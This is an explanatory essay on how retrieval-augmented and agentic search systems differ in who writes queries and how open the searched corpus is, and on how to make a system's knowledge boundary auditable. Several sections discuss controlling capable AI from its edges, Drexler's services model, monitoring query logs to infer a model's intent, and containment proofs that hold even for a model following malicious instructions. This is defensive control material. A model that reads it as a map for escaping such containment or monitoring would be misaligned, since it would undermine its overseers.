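# Who Writes the Queries and What Can Be Searched: Query Autonomy and Corpus Openness in Retrieval Design

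## How does a language model search, and which two design choices does that involve?

A language model can draw on two kinds of material when it answers a question. One is its parametric knowledge, which it acquired in training and holds in its weights, the numbers that make up the network. The other is the text it is given, which consists of the question, the instructions and any documents a search has retrieved. Parametric knowledge goes out of date once training ends, and it is hard to trace a sentence based on it back to a source. Documents usually have a title and a date, a reader can open them, and an operator can replace them overnight. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means having a language model answer from documents fetched at the time of the question.

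Anyone who builds a search system around a language model must choose what writes the queries and what those queries can search. The queries can come from a fixed program or from the model itself, and the material searched can be anything from a closed, curated collection to the live web. These choices are independent, since a model can write its own queries for a closed archive and a fixed program can send a user's question straight to Google. But certain combinations are so common that "RAG" tends to suggest a fixed procedure over private documents, and "agentic search" or "deep research" a model that searches the web freely. The difference matters to anyone who must later establish what a system could and could not have consulted for an answer.

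### From a corpus to an answer

The corpus is the set of documents that a search can return, and preparing it takes work before the first search. For *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) took the December 20, 2018 version of English Wikipedia, removed the tables, infoboxes and lists, and split the articles into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's title in front.

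No model can read 21 million passages for every question. A system therefore needs an index, a data structure built in advance so that a program can search the corpus quickly. It also needs a retriever, which takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents. Karpukhin and colleagues define the retriever as a function that takes a question $q$ and a corpus $\mathcal{C}$ and returns a much smaller set of $k$ texts. Engineers call these the top-k results, and $k$ can be as low as 3 or as high as 100. The model does not see any text ranked after the first $k$ in that search.

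The older way of ranking matches words. Its standard formula, BM25, grew out of a retrieval system at London's City University in the 1980s and 1990s. For a query $Q$ with the words $q_1, \dots, q_n$, a document $D$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

where $f(q_i,D)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length and avgdl is the average length in the corpus. The constant $k_1$ limits how much repetition of a word can add, and $b$ sets how strongly the formula discounts long documents. IDF, the inverse document frequency, rewards rare words. In a corpus of 21 million passages, a word that occurs in 21 of them has a weight of about 13.8, and a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7.

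Dense retrieval compares vectors instead. One neural network, an encoder, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the system of Karpukhin and colleagues), and a second encoder does the same to the query. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, $\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$. Training moves the vectors of questions towards those of the passages that answer them. Because a passage's vector does not depend on the query, the operator can compute all 21 million passage vectors once and store them in the index.

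The two methods fail on different questions. Suppose a user asks who the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings* is, and the useful passage describes an actor known for playing "the villain Sauron". BM25 can't connect "bad guy" with "villain", but a dense retriever can. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found a passage with the answer among the top 20 results for 78.4% of questions with dense retrieval and 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better on the same measure, with 68.8% against 63.2%. They suspect this is partly because the people who wrote SQuAD's questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words. A retriever's performance depends on how the query is phrased, which is one reason it matters who writes it.

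Once the passages are in, the model writes the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the work that gave RAG its name, joined this dense retriever to BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$p(y|x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z|x)\,p_\theta(y|x,z)$$

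For each retrieved passage $z$, the generator estimates the probability of the answer given that passage. The system weights each probability by the retriever's estimate of the passage's relevance, then adds up the weighted probabilities. Later systems often skip the sum and paste the top passages into the model's input.

A model can also search without a retriever. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes models that read the raw files of a corpus with command-line tools such as grep, which scans text for an exact string or pattern. Each broad scan goes through the whole corpus, which is a problem when the corpus is large. Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, cite a test in which growing the corpus from 100,000 to 200,000 documents raised the average number of tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9 and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points.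 Their system uses BM25, a word-matching method, to pull a bounded set of files into a folder, and the model then uses its command-line tools inside that folder. The type of retriever is therefore a separate decision from who writes the queries and what can be searched, since the same word-matching method can serve either a fixed program or a model that searches for itself.

### One question, searched twice

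*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses as a worked example the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" Answering it requires knowing that the perfume is Britney Spears's and that she was born in McComb, Mississippi.

In a fixed pipeline, code sets the steps and the number of searches before the question arrives. The simplest one sends the question to the retriever word for word, takes the top three passages, places them in the model's input and asks for an answer. Jin and colleagues do not show a pipeline's run on this question, but its likely course is easy to reconstruct. Wikipedia's article on the perfume shares several words with the query and should rank near the top. It names Spears, then moves on to sales, awards and notes of magnolia and pear. Her birthplace is in a different article, her biography, and the query contains neither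 her name nor much else that would bring that article up. By now the pipeline has finished searching. The model either supplies the birthplace from parametric knowledge or gets the answer wrong. (A comparison model that had no search at all took the singer to be Beyoncé and answered Houston.)

Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) encountered this difficulty on a larger scale in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*. Their program sent each question verbatim to Google Search, split the top 20 pages into six-sentence paragraphs and kept the 50 that best matched the question. Those paragraphs contained the answer for 85% of questions in Natural Questions, where a typical item asks how many episodes a television season had. The figure was only 55.5% for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, such as how Yeshahework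 Yilma's mother was related to the man who ruled Ethiopia from 1930 to 1974. The two question sets differ in more than the number of steps, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of relying on a single verbatim query. Still, Lazaridou and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of the questions and call for systems that learn to search.

Agentic search is a loop in which the model writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. In the system of Jin and colleagues, instructions tell the model to put a query between two markers whenever it lacks some knowledge. A surrounding program stops the model at the closing marker, runs the query through the retriever and inserts the top three passages. The model then continues writing with those passages in view. On the perfume question, it first searched for "Curious fragrance information" and got the article that names Spears.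 Its next query, "Britney Spears birthplace", returned a passage that mentions McComb, Mississippi. Before answering, it ran a third search it did not need, "McComb, Mississippi location". Jin and colleagues interpret this search as a check on its own conclusion.

The query about Spears's birthplace could not have existed before the first search, because its key words came out of the first result. Xu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *RAVine*, a framework for evaluating search agents, write the loop down formally. At step $t$ the model $\mathcal{M}$ sees the question $q$ and the history $H_{t-1}$ of everything so far, and picks a tool $\tau_t$ and an input $p_t$ for it. The tool returns an observation $o_t$, and all three join the history:

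$$(\tau_t,p_t)=\mathcal{M}(q,H_{t-1}),\qquad o_t=\tau_t(p_t),\qquad H_t=H_{t-1}\cup\{(\tau_t,p_t,o_t)\}$$

The model has two tools. One takes a query and returns a list of pages, and the other takes an address and returns the page. The simple pipeline has no $H$, so the query depends only on the question.

### Query autonomy

Query autonomy is the extent to which the model, rather than fixed code, decides whether to search, what to search for and how often. At the low end, the retriever receives the user's words unchanged. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) calls this naïve RAG. The original RAG system and the Google pipeline of Lazaridou and colleagues both work this way.

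Many pipelines add a module that rewrites the query. The one that Ferrazzi and colleagues tested prompts a language model to write a short paragraph that would answer the question, then searches with that paragraph, because a made-up answer tends to look more like a real passage than a question does. The model writes the query but has hardly any autonomy over the search, because the code requires a rewrite for every question and then runs one search.

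A router decides whether to search at all. Ferrazzi and colleagues gave theirs two sets of sample questions, one that called for retrieval and one that did not, and it sorted each new question by its similarity to the samples. Again, the model that writes the answer does not make the decision. Adding a router, a rewriter and a reranker (a component that re-sorts the results) produces what they call enhanced RAG, which is still a fixed pipeline.

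*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) falls between a pipeline and a loop. The model writes a query to suit the index, but it must do so before seeing any pages, and it cannot react to the results.

A model controls its own search when it can choose, at every step, whether to search again or answer. Most systems limit how long this can continue. The instructions that Jin and colleagues give their model allow unlimited searches, but the code around it stops after four actions by default. The perfume example, with three searches and an answer, reaches that limit exactly. Zhuang and colleagues allow 100 model calls and an hour per question. In a free loop, at the far end of the scale, the model decides when it has enough information to stop, and any limit is so high that it seldom matters. Because every system eventually runs out of time or money, there is no sharp line between a generous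 limit and a free loop.

A place on this scale describes what the model is allowed to do, which can be more than it actually does. When Ferrazzi and colleagues let an agent decide whether to repeat its retrieval, it did so in 10% of cases.

### Corpus openness

Corpus openness is how far the searchable documents extend beyond a fixed set that the operator chose. It combines three properties. The first is who may add documents. Almost anyone can add to the web, including people who want to mislead a model, while perhaps four staff members can add to a hospital's library of guidelines. The second is whether the contents are frozen. If those four update the library every week, the same query can return different documents in March and April, even though outsiders can't add anything. The third is whether anyone has judged the documents fit for the purpose.

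These properties are often correlated. The live web is open on all of them, and a vetted handbook that nobody edits is closed on all of them. But many corpora are mixed. Anyone could edit the articles in the December 2018 Wikipedia dump until it was made, but nobody can edit the dumped copies. If anyone selected the articles, it was Wikipedia's editors, since the researchers who built an index on the dump chose only the encyclopedia as a whole. A web search restricted to a list of trusted sites is mixed in a different way, because somebody selected the sites but their owners keep changing the pages.

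A closed corpus is one where the operator controls which documents are included and can list them. It can still include poor documents, and it can contain millions of web pages. Xu and colleagues needed stable material for grading long reports, because the web and the right answers to questions about the world both change over time. They used MS MARCO V2.1, a deduplicated collection of 10,960,555 web documents from Bing. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* uses a Wikipedia corpus of 25,587,229 indexed documents.

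Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, wanted to train a search agent by trial and error over millions of searches. Doing this on the live web would have been slow, expensive and unstable, so they built a local store of web pages to use instead. They had a language model generate questions from Wikipedia and BBC News articles, used a search engine to find web pages related to each question, and added those pages to the store. The store reached about 32 million pages from more than a million domains. A local search engine answered queries over it in about 0.15 seconds, and the training run made 73.2 million tool calls without using the internet.

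A search engine's ranking selected those 32 million pages and nobody vetted them individually, so in that respect the corpus resembles the web. Unlike the web, though, it has an operator who fully controls which pages it contains. After generating a question from an article, Qu and colleagues deleted the article from the corpus so that the agent would have to find the answer another way.

A closed corpus is versioned if the operator keeps identified snapshots of it, so that earlier states remain searchable. Lewis and colleagues showed early on how much a model's accuracy can depend on the snapshot it searches. They built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another from December 2018. Using the same model and querying method with each index, they asked about 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between those dates (e.g. "Who is the President of Peru?"). The model named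 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders were from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%.

### Four combinations

If each choice is simplified to its two extremes, there are four kinds of system, and researchers or companies have built all of them. Lewis and colleagues combined a fixed pipeline with a closed corpus. Lazaridou and colleagues kept the pipeline but opened the corpus, partly because they did not want their model confined to static snapshots of Wikipedia. Jin and colleagues had their model write its own queries but kept the corpus closed, using a Wikipedia dump from 2018. The best-known system that combines model-written queries with an open corpus is a product, which OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes as an agent that spends 5 to 30 minutes on a task, works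 through hundreds of online sources and changes its approach as it reads.

| | Closed corpus | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed pipeline** | Lewis and colleagues: the question itself is the query; one search over 21 million passages from the December 2018 Wikipedia | Lazaridou and colleagues: the question goes verbatim to Google Search; the program reads the top 20 pages |
| **Agentic search** | Jin and colleagues: the model writes each query, within four actions by default, over a 2018 Wikipedia dump | OpenAI's deep research: the model plans, searches, backtracks and searches again on the live web |

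Real systems fall between the corners, and some move. Qu and colleagues trained their agent with reinforcement learning in the agentic, closed corner, using the local store. For the final tests, they connected its search and browse tools to online services and the live web. This kind of loop only needs a tool that accepts a query and returns results, so the operator can choose what the tool searches.

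### How two choices came to look like one

The habit of treating the two design choices as a single step from old to new goes back to 2021. In *WebGPT*, an OpenAI project, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each turn the model could send a query to Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage for later use, or stop and answer. In the evaluations it could take up to 100 actions. Unlike the RAG system of the year before, *WebGPT* let the model control the search, and the corpus was everything Bing indexed rather than one encyclopedia.

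The reasons for this were largely practical, as the open corpus came with a convenient retriever. According to Nakano and colleagues, earlier work had focused on finding better documents for a given query. They wanted to study the higher-level task of using a search engine to answer a question, and a commercial search engine was already powerful, covered many up-to-date documents and spared them the work on retrieval. In principle, they could also have studied query-writing with a closed index, but someone would have had to build a good one. Lazaridou and colleagues describe a similar motive in other work at the time, where researchers used commercial search engines to avoid building and maintaining an index of the web.

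The deep-research products of 2025 brought the same combination to a much larger public. OpenAI trained its version by reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks and launched it in February 2025 with access to the open web and to files that the user uploads. It did not add a way to restrict web searches to trusted sites until a year later. Such a product differs from an older company chatbot, which runs a single search over a folder of internal documents, in who writes the queries, what the search can reach and usually how strong the model is. If the newer system gives better answers, one cannot tell from the comparison which of these differences is responsible.

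Terminology has made things worse. Jin and colleagues use the terms "search engine" and "real-time retrieval" for searches of a Wikipedia dump that was more than six years old when their work came out. More recent definitions are clearer. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) defines agentic search as models using search tools in loops, and counts grep, BM25, dense retrieval and live web search equally as tools, so the definition doesn't depend on the corpus. Tool names can still be misleading. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) describes a mode in which the agent's search tool is still called `web_search`, even though it covers only a closed corpus of Wikipedia and a sample of stored web text, and live page fetching is switched off.

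## What is an auditable knowledge boundary, and why do service-based designs want one?

An outsider who saw only the tool name `web_search` would guess wrong about what that last system could have read. A system's knowledge boundary separates what it could have consulted for an answer from what it could not. The boundary is auditable if someone who did not build the system can establish from records where it lies, without having to trust the operator or the model. According to *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), such records are useful only if a program can mechanically answer common audit questions from them. One sample question is which claims in a final report have no supporting evidence.

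Suppose a hospital's assistant recommends a dose from a withdrawn guideline. The hospital will want to know whether the guideline was still inside the knowledge boundary, the set of documents the assistant could find. To learn whether the assistant opened it, the hospital will also need the search log, which records the queries and documents from that run.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a general case for such boundaries before the term "retrieval-augmented generation" existed. He was writing about controlling very capable AI and said little about search, but most of his argument applies there too.

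### The AI services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes an AI services model, in which general capability comes from many bounded services that each perform a task for a client, such as translating a text, designing a part or criticising a plan. Drexler was arguing against a picture then common among safety researchers, in which advanced AI arrives as a single autonomous agent with its own goals. The collection of services is general because one service develops new ones, so a client can always commission a system for a task that no existing service covers. Some of these systems may be agents, but no single agent has to do everything. Drexler did not present the model as a guarantee of safety. He expected such services to make dangerous agents easier to build, and saw no clear line between safe and unsafe systems. Clark (2026), in issue 441 of the AI research newsletter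 *Import AI*, credits Drexler with sensing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services.

### Controlling a system from its edges

Nobody can inspect a deep-learning system and read off what information it contains, and Drexler thought it unwise to assume that this would change. He argued that we can still know a good deal about the scope of a system's information by controlling its inputs. Information that is absent from those inputs "in both training and use" will be absent from the system's algorithms, state and outputs. This boundary is not exact, because a system can infer things it was never given, but inference has limits. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

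Information theory has a theorem with much the same content, the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be something that could have been otherwise, such as the name of Peru's president. Let $Z$ be everything the system has ever received, and $Y$ its output. If $X$ can affect $Y$ only by way of $Z$, then

$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Z)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The output can't reveal more about the president than the inputs did. The formula leaves room for inference too, because $Z$ as a whole may give $X$ away even if no single document in it states $X$. And $Z$ covers the training text as well as whatever the system reads later. An operator who controls only the later reading has put no limit on the total.

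Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, had already sketched a way to control both. A capable AI system would first compress a learning system into the smallest version that could still learn ("MDL" stands for minimum description length). This would remove vocabulary and facts, which take up a lot of space and are easy to teach again. Developers would then teach copies of this nearly empty learner from selected material, one specialty per copy, and could reset each copy to a fixed starting state before every task so that nothing accumulated across tasks. Drexler calls controlling the information that goes in *knowledge metering*. Because the learner starts almost empty, an auditor can account for what the specialists trained from it were taught, however they encode it.

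Drexler thought some limits on inference were clear. No system, however clever, could guess the dictionary of Klingon or of Chicomuceltec, a Mayan language. But he wrote that how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

The language models that companies now attach to search tools don't meet the condition about training, because their makers train them on enormous amounts of text before anyone has decided which corpus they will search. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a retrospective written more than four years after the 2019 work, criticizes it for neglecting foundation models, the broadly trained models that developers adapt to many tasks. The retrospective's author had the impression from the 2019 work that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each job. A closed corpus therefore controls only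 what the model reads in use, and knowledge in the weights can still fill a gap. In *Beyond Memory* (2026), for example, an agent that could not read a web page filled the gap this way and gave "prior knowledge" as its source.

The services model can hold without the condition. Drexler allowed for services with broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, improves as it learns more about sport, chemistry and human motives, but its task is still to translate text. He offered limits on information as one of several controls and did not claim that any of them was necessary or sufficient.

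### Limits that carry through, and queries that show intent

A limit on the information a component receives still holds when that component is part of a larger system. As Drexler put it, a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however the components encode their messages. This is much of the appeal for people who build systems from services, because an auditor can examine each component's inputs without having to understand the messages between components.

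*AISAC* (2025) describes a scientific assistant for the US Department of Energy that works this way. A coordinating "driver" agent calls on helper agents, each of which can search a corpus shared by the whole project, a private corpus of its own, or both. If the helpers' corpora are $C_1,\dots,C_m$, the documents that reach the driver through them all lie in $C_1\cup\dots\cup C_m$, and an auditor needs $m$ lists to state that bound. The designers also made the user explicitly start each build or refresh of a corpus, so an auditor can look up that event later. However, a helper's settings don't fully limit what it receives, because the driver can quote one helper's private material in its instructions to another.

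Drexler also saw a use for the record of which services a system calls. If a system that organises food production calls services for preparing and delivering food, that is unremarkable, but calls to services for synthesising neurotoxins that can be delivered in food might set off a warning. He called this a kind of "mind reading", because the observer learns what a plan is about without decoding any internal representation. Separately, he argued that if developers train a system with access to an efficient outside resource, then under the right pressures it won't develop the same capability internally, and using that capability will involve using an identifiable resource.

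In a retrieval system, the queries are the access pattern. A simple fixed pipeline's access pattern is uninformative because its only query is a copy of the user's question. When Jin and colleagues' model searched for "Britney Spears birthplace", the log showed that it had already identified the singer and was looking for the second fact. Query autonomy therefore strengthens monitoring as a control, because a monitor learns about the model's line of inquiry only if the model has some say in what to search for. This information is still partial, since a log of queries and documents does not show which passage the model relied on for which sentence.

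By 2025 Drexler was writing about retrieval directly. *Large Knowledge Models*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, proposes moving knowledge out of a model's weights and into separate data objects. Each object can carry a note of its source, and an operator can add, update or remove it without retraining the model. He asks system builders for knowledge bases that are traceable and preserve provenance (the record of where information came from). Yet his example of outside information reducing reliance on a model's "faulty, opaque, and too-creative memories" is OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the live web. In 2015 he had listed internet access among the application risks that needed study.

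This is consistent if traceability and containment are separate properties. A web-searching agent is traceable when it cites a page for every claim and readers can follow each citation, but it isn't contained, because nobody can list the pages it might have found instead. The word "boundary" covers both properties, so it is too imprecise for deciding which of them a given design keeps or loses.

### What an auditor can check

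Seven properties cover most of what people want from a knowledge boundary, and an auditor can test them one at a time.

| Property | How an auditor tests it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can list the corpus | Ask for a manifest with one entry per document | Corpus |
| The version is pinned | Compare a fingerprint of the files with the one recorded at the time of the run | Corpus |
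| Returned documents lie inside the corpus | Look up every document in the search log in the manifest | Search tools |
| Claims trace to documents | Follow each claim to a passage and read it | Mainly the model that writes the answer |
| A run is repeatable | Run it again and compare | Corpus and query writer |
| Absence is verifiable | Scan the whole snapshot without using the model | Corpus |
| A deleted document is gone | Look for it in the files, the index and any copies | Corpus |

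A source's name and date don't fully specify a corpus, because its contents also depend on how the source was prepared. For one of its tests, *CORE* (2026), which presents a search method for deep-research agents, starts with the English Wikipedia of November 1, 2023. It removes redirects and pages under 200 characters and cuts articles off at 200,000 characters, leaving 6,083,989 documents. The Wikipedia corpus in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* has more than four times as many. An operator can identify the exact version by storing a cryptographic hash of the prepared files, a short string that for practical purposes changes whenever any character in them does. A program can list and hash even very large corpora, such as another in *CORE* with 553,240,576 documents, which no group of people could have read. A complete list shows which documents a corpus contains, but not whether they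 are accurate.

To check that returned documents belong to the corpus, an auditor needs a log that identifies them. In *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), the interface to a database of papers returns an "evidence snapshot" with each search, containing the query, any rewritten form of it, the identifiers of the papers and passages, and their scores. For production use, the paper recommends storing the index version and a timestamp with the snapshot. Without the version, an identifier may lead the auditor to a text that someone has edited since the search.

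**Tracing claims.** Neither a closed corpus nor a fixed pipeline ensures that the answer follows from the documents. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that current logs record actions and references but not the links from evidence to individual claims. It proposes four measures: how many claims can be traced to a source, whether the source supports the claim, whether the system reports conflicts between sources, and whether a person can verify the result faster than they could redo the work. The query writer can affect the last measure, because a reader who doubts a sentence may have to look through five documents after one search and a hundred after twenty, unless the system has recorded which document it used.

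Repeating a run requires the old snapshot and the old queries, and a model may word its queries differently the second time.

The biggest difference between a closed corpus and the web is that you can verify what a closed corpus lacks. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fixed corpus of 100,195 web documents for testing deep-research agents. The documents average about 5,179 words each and total roughly 519 million. An ordinary computer can scan all of that text for a drug's name and confirm that it never occurs, which nobody can do for the live web.

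However, the scan shows only that a string is absent, and the auditor may care whether a fact is absent. A document could describe the drug without naming it, or two documents could together imply something neither states, which is Drexler's problem of inference on a smaller scale. When an agent reports that it found nothing, the corpus may lack the information or the query may have been badly worded. The reliability of that report therefore depends on who writes the queries, even though the contents of the snapshot don't.

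**Deletion.** A versioned corpus complicates deletion. If the hospital withdraws a guideline in April, the March snapshot has to keep it so that people can still check the answers from March. Deletion must then mean removing the guideline from the snapshot that the live tools search, including the index and any cached copies. An operator legally required to erase the text everywhere could no longer repeat some old runs. Deleting a document also doesn't delete the fact in it, which Qu and colleagues counted on when they deleted the articles behind their training questions.

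### Why the query writer cannot leave the corpus

A short argument shows that a model that writes its own queries can't break the third of the seven properties, provided that its tools work as specified. People seem more likely to expect such a model to break this property than any of the others, because its searches aren't known in advance the way a fixed pipeline's steps are.

Let $C$ be a snapshot of the corpus, and let $\tau_t$ and $p_t$ again be the tool and the input that the model picks at step $t$. Suppose that every available tool returns only documents from the snapshot, whatever the input:

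$$\tau(p)\subseteq C\quad\text{for every tool }\tau\text{ and every input }p$$

After $n$ steps, the documents that the model has received are the union of the results:

$$D_n=\bigcup_{t=1}^{n}\tau_t(p_t)\subseteq C$$

Each set in the union is a subset of $C$, so the union is too. This holds whether $p_t$ is the user's question, the output of a fixed rewriting module, or the output of a model that has read everything returned so far or is following malicious instructions. If each step returns at most $k$ documents, then $|D_n|\le\min(nk,|C|)$.

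Chen and colleagues' retriever returns five documents per search, so a pipeline that searches once receives 5 of the corpus's 100,195 documents, or 0.005%. A model that searches twenty times receives at most 100, about 0.1%, and fewer if the same document comes up twice. In their experiments with BM25 as the retriever, OpenAI's o3 averaged 25.93 searches per question, enough to return at most about 130 documents, and GPT-5 averaged 23.23. The extra searches can give a model twenty or more times as much of the corpus, but the corpus itself stays fixed at 100,195 documents.

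The models could read even less, because Chen and colleagues saved money by cutting off every result after its first 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a small part of a typical document. A precise account of the boundary would therefore list the passages the tools can return, since a list of whole documents gives only an outer limit.

Query autonomy does prevent an auditor from predicting which documents the model will receive for a given question. With a single-search pipeline and a deterministic retriever, the auditor can identify the five documents before the model runs, and a cautious hospital could review them in advance for its most common questions. When the model writes the queries, the auditor knows beforehand only that the documents will come from the 100,195 in the corpus, and must read the log afterward to learn which hundred the model received.

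### What the proof assumes about the tools

The condition applies to every tool the model has, not only search. The agent in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* worked on the same BrowseComp-Plus corpus through a terminal, with no index. Containment then depends on how the operator has configured the machine, because a terminal that can scan one folder can normally read others, and it can download web pages unless somebody has cut off the network. Page-opening tools are a less obvious risk. Web pages in a corpus contain links, and a tool that opens any address it receives will follow a link out of the corpus. Notes saved from earlier sessions and messages from other agents also count as tools here, since they put text in front of the model.

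The snapshot must also stay fixed throughout a run. If the operator updates the corpus partway through, the results can come from either the old version or the new one, and an auditor who checks them against only one version's list may find documents that aren't on it.

Some search tools use a language model to summarise pages before returning them. Such a summary can carry the identifier of a document in $C$, and so pass the membership check, while containing a sentence that appears in no document. The proof therefore covers only stored text that the tool returns unchanged, and an operator who wants summaries has to keep the originals with them.

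The operator can meet all of these conditions without relying on the model's behavior or understanding its internals. A small program between the tools and the model can look up each returned identifier in the manifest, compare the text with the stored copy and block whatever doesn't match. This is the kind of control at the edge that Drexler had in mind, and it works the same way for weak and strong models. But it limits only the documents that reach the model, and the answer also draws on the user's question, the instructions and the weights.

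### The objection that tools lose to agents

Anyone who prefers bounded services has to consider whether they can compete. A "tool AI" computes an answer and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, while an "agent AI" takes actions itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons.

One reason is economic, because people in the loop are slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a decision takes, no improvement in the software can make the whole process more than twice as fast.

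The other advantage of agents is intelligence, which bears directly on search. Some data points are more informative than others, so a system that chooses what to look at, how long to compute and what to ask for next will learn more from the same effort than one that takes what it is given. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always behave like one by not acting, as long as it can learn when acting doesn't help. On this view, a fixed pipeline is a tool, and anyone who insists on one for auditability will be outcompeted by someone who doesn't.

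This is a strong argument against fixed pipelines but a weaker one against closed corpora, because Gwern treats the two design choices as one. His list of outside resources that an agent can learn to use includes "large databases or the Internet", without distinguishing between them. Yet some of his best evidence concerns choice within a fixed collection. In active learning, a system picks which examples from an existing pool it wants a person to label. In a toy version, the examples lie along a line, those to the left of some point are "no" and those to the right are "yes", and the system has to find the point. With examples drawn at random, getting the error down to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels. If the system can choose, it can ask about the middle of the remaining range each time and needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of 1%, that is roughly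 100 labels against 7. The pool is the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from letting the system choose which examples to label.

An operator can therefore hand over the choice of queries and keep control of the corpus. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes organisations of AI systems in which some propose plans, others criticise them and others carry out bounded tasks within set budgets. Drexler stresses that the design specifies roles and relationships but leaves open what fills them, so an arbitrarily capable model could take any role. Writing queries can be one such role, with a budget of twenty searches, while somebody else decides what belongs in $C$. The engineering system sketched in the appendix to his earlier *MDL Intelligence Distillation* has a similar division of labour, in which design generators can draw on a catalogue of earlier solutions and a separate curator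 stores and indexes the designs that are new and good enough to keep. The economic argument has little force here, because a program checks membership in a fraction of a second and no person has to approve each query.

The reply answers only part of the essay. Gwern ranks image-recognition systems by how freely they get their data. Systems that can concentrate on chosen parts of their dataset beat those that receive random images, systems that can request specific kinds of new images do better again, and systems that can search Google Images for the most informative one do "better still". Only the first of these gains is available inside a closed corpus. His trivial proof also covers the other gains, since a system with access to the whole web could always confine itself to the hospital's library, provided it can tell when the rest of the web is unhelpful or hostile. If a doctor needs a guideline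 that came out yesterday and the snapshot is from last month, no query will find it.

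## What does letting the model write the queries change when the corpus stays the same?

When the snapshot contains the guideline the doctor needs, a search still has to find it. To measure how much model-written queries help, researchers can give a fixed pipeline and an agent the same documents and retriever, then compare the results. Only a few have made this comparison directly. Many more have compared agents on a shared corpus, and some of their figures also show how a single fixed query would have performed.

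### Same documents, with and without a loop

Ferrazzi and colleagues compared their enhanced pipeline, which had a router, rewriter and reranker, with an agent whose only tool was retrieval. They used four public datasets: finance questions (FiQA), Google queries to answer from Wikipedia (Natural Questions), claims to check against Wikipedia (FEVER) and forum questions about English grammar (CQADupStack). They evaluated the systems on four dimensions: whether to search, how to word the query, how to improve a poor list of results, and how much a stronger or weaker language model changes the outcome.

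For the first dimension, Ferrazzi and colleagues mixed questions that suited the knowledge base with off-topic ones generated by GPT-4o. They measured F1, which combines recall (the share of suitable questions for which the system searched) with precision (the share of its searches that were for suitable questions). The agent did slightly better than the router on finance (98.8 against 95.7) and grammar (99.8 against 96.6), but much worse on FEVER (64.6 against 87.9). Its recall on FEVER was 49.3%, which, with an F1 of 64.6, implies a precision of about 94%. The agent therefore made few needless searches but failed to search for about half the claims it should have looked up, which contradicts the paper's explanation that needless searching lowered its score.

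For the wording of queries they used nDCG@10, a measure of how well a ranking puts relevant documents near the top. If $l_i$ is the relevance of the document at rank $i$ (in the simplest case 1 or 0), then

$$\text{DCG@}K=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{2^{l_i}-1}{\log_2(1+i)},\qquad \text{nDCG@}K=\frac{\text{DCG@}K}{\max\text{DCG@}K}$$

where the maximum is the score of the best possible ordering. For a question with one relevant document, nDCG@10 is 1 if that document comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.29 if it comes tenth, and 0 if it isn't in the top ten. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100 and speak of points.

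Searching with the user's own words scored 50.3 points on average, compared with 52.8 for the pipeline, which rewrites every query, and 55.6 for the agent. Much of the agent's lead over the pipeline came from Natural Questions, where the agent scored 51.7 and the pipeline 43.9. On finance and grammar, searching with the user's own words scored higher than either kind of rewriting. Ferrazzi and colleagues credit the agent's freedom to decide whether and how to rewrite each query. That is hard to confirm, because its instructions were always to search with a passage that answers the question, which is also what the pipeline's rewriter produces.

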